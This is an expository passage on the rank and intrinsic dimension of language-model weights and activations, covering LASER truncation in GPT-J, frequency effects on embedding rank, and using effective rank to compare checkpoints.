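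Intrinsic dimension differs from rank because a curved arrangement can spread over many directions. Suppose an embedding places each number on four circles with different frequencies. As the number changes, its vector moves along a single closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spans eight directions. A simple arrangement can therefore have a high rank.

In the language models, the activations had 4,096 entries but an intrinsic dimension in the tens. The dimension peaked in the middle layers. This peak was absent in untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. Shuffling the words of the input lowered the dimension considerably. The layers around the peak were the first whose activations could be used to detect grammar and meaning reasonably well, and models in which the peak began earlier tended to predict text better.

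Here, the more structured input produced the higher dimension, whereas in the image classifiers, random labels raised the rank of the weights. The two results are compatible because shuffling a trained model's input removes relationships that the model could have represented, while training on random labels forces a network to store arbitrary answers. Still, they make it risky to assume that structure means fewer directions in every kind of measurement.

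### Deleting the weak directions

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, tested what the weak directions of a language model's weights contain. Their method, LASER, truncates chosen weight matrices without retraining. They searched over matrices, layers and amounts of truncation, and kept the combination that helped most.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, rank truncation in a single layer raised accuracy on CounterFact from 13.3% to 24.1%. CounterFact asks for facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The gains came mostly from truncating feed-forward weights in later layers, while truncating them in early layers hurt performance. The 24.1% is the best result from a search, so it shows that some truncations help, not that a typical one does.

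The improvement was greatest for facts that appeared rarely in the training data. Before truncation, the model often answered questions about these facts with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak directions of the matrix, the model produced either common words like these or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the strong and weak directions produce conflicting answers, and that combining them often gives a wrong answer.

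This could happen if, for example, the strong directions gave "French" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 1.5, while the weak directions added 0 to "French" and 1 to "the". With the full matrix, "the" would score higher, by 2.5 to 2. Deleting the weak directions would put "French" back in the lead.

This does not show that strong directions contain rules and weak ones contain memorized material, because "French" is a memorized answer too. Truncation replaced one stored association with another in the model's output, and it helped recall of rare facts the most. If the strong directions contained mainly rules, one would expect truncation to harm such recall.

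The weak directions had some use, as Staats and colleagues also found. Truncation made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. The common words that interfere with factual answers are often the right prediction in other text.

### How word frequency lowers rank

A language model's embedding matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and some tokens are far more common than others. These differences in frequency can lower the matrix's rank even if the model learns no relationship between tokens. This problem hardly arises in modular addition, because every number appears about equally often.

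The training loss changes a token's row in the input embedding only when the token appears in the text, but weight decay, if applied to the embedding, shrinks every row at every step. The norms of rare tokens' rows therefore tend to shrink, although optimizers such as AdamW can weaken this effect by rescaling the gradients.

Suppose 100 tokens have perpendicular rows of length 1, so that both the effective rank and the stable rank are 100. If the rows of the 90 rarest tokens shrink to length 0.1, the effective rank falls to 57 and the stable rank to 10.9, because the singular values of a matrix with perpendicular rows are the lengths of its rows. The rows are still perpendicular, and the matrix is as much a lookup table as before.

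A different effect occurs in the unembedding, which scores the possible next tokens. For features h, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the row of token c is

$$(p_c - y_c)\,h,$$

where p_c is the probability the model gave to c, and y_c is 1 if c came next and 0 otherwise. A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly every step pushes its row slightly away from h. If the features for different texts have a large part in common, the rows of thousands of rare tokens all move in the same direction.

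This shared movement affects stable rank most. Adding the same vector of length 0.5 to each of 1,000 perpendicular rows of length 1, in a direction perpendicular to all of them, lowers the effective rank only from 1,000 to 972 but lowers the stable rank from 1,000 to 5. As with features, subtracting the average row before measuring removes this effect. Some models use one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, so both effects can occur in the same matrix.

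Li and colleagues found that class frequency also affects rank in a small linear model with fewer features than classes. When some classes were more common than others, the model learned the common ones first and its rank rose. It then encoded the rare classes largely along directions that were already strong, and its rank fell. The rank did not fall when all classes were equally common, when the model had enough features for all the classes, or when it trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

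Unequal frequencies therefore contributed to a fall in rank that could be mistaken for the discovery of a rule. The experiment covered the features and output weights of a toy model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a real model's embedding. A control for a small language model could keep every context but shuffle the next tokens among them. This would preserve the frequencies but remove the link between each context and its next token.

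### Using rank in large models

Effective rank is still useful for comparing a large model with its earlier checkpoints, or with models that differ in only a few training settings. The comparison should use the same layer, measure and inputs. In self-supervised vision, effective rank can narrow many training runs down to a few candidates without labelled images. Judging by Gulcehre and colleagues' results, it is much less suitable for choosing between reinforcement learning agents, unless the agents share an activation function and have similar learning rates.

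A sudden fall in feature rank is a good reason to check for collapse. For a language model, measuring how well it predicts the same text is a more direct check and needs no labels either. Rank can also show which layers have changed.

Rank can also help researchers decide where to look for a rule. They could test checkpoints from before and after a fall in rank on problems that require a rule and whose answers are not in the training data, such as sums of long random numbers. They could then truncate the matrices that lost rank and compare how this affects the sums and the recall of facts. If the model could still do the sums but could no longer recall the facts, the remaining directions would be good candidates for a structured solution.
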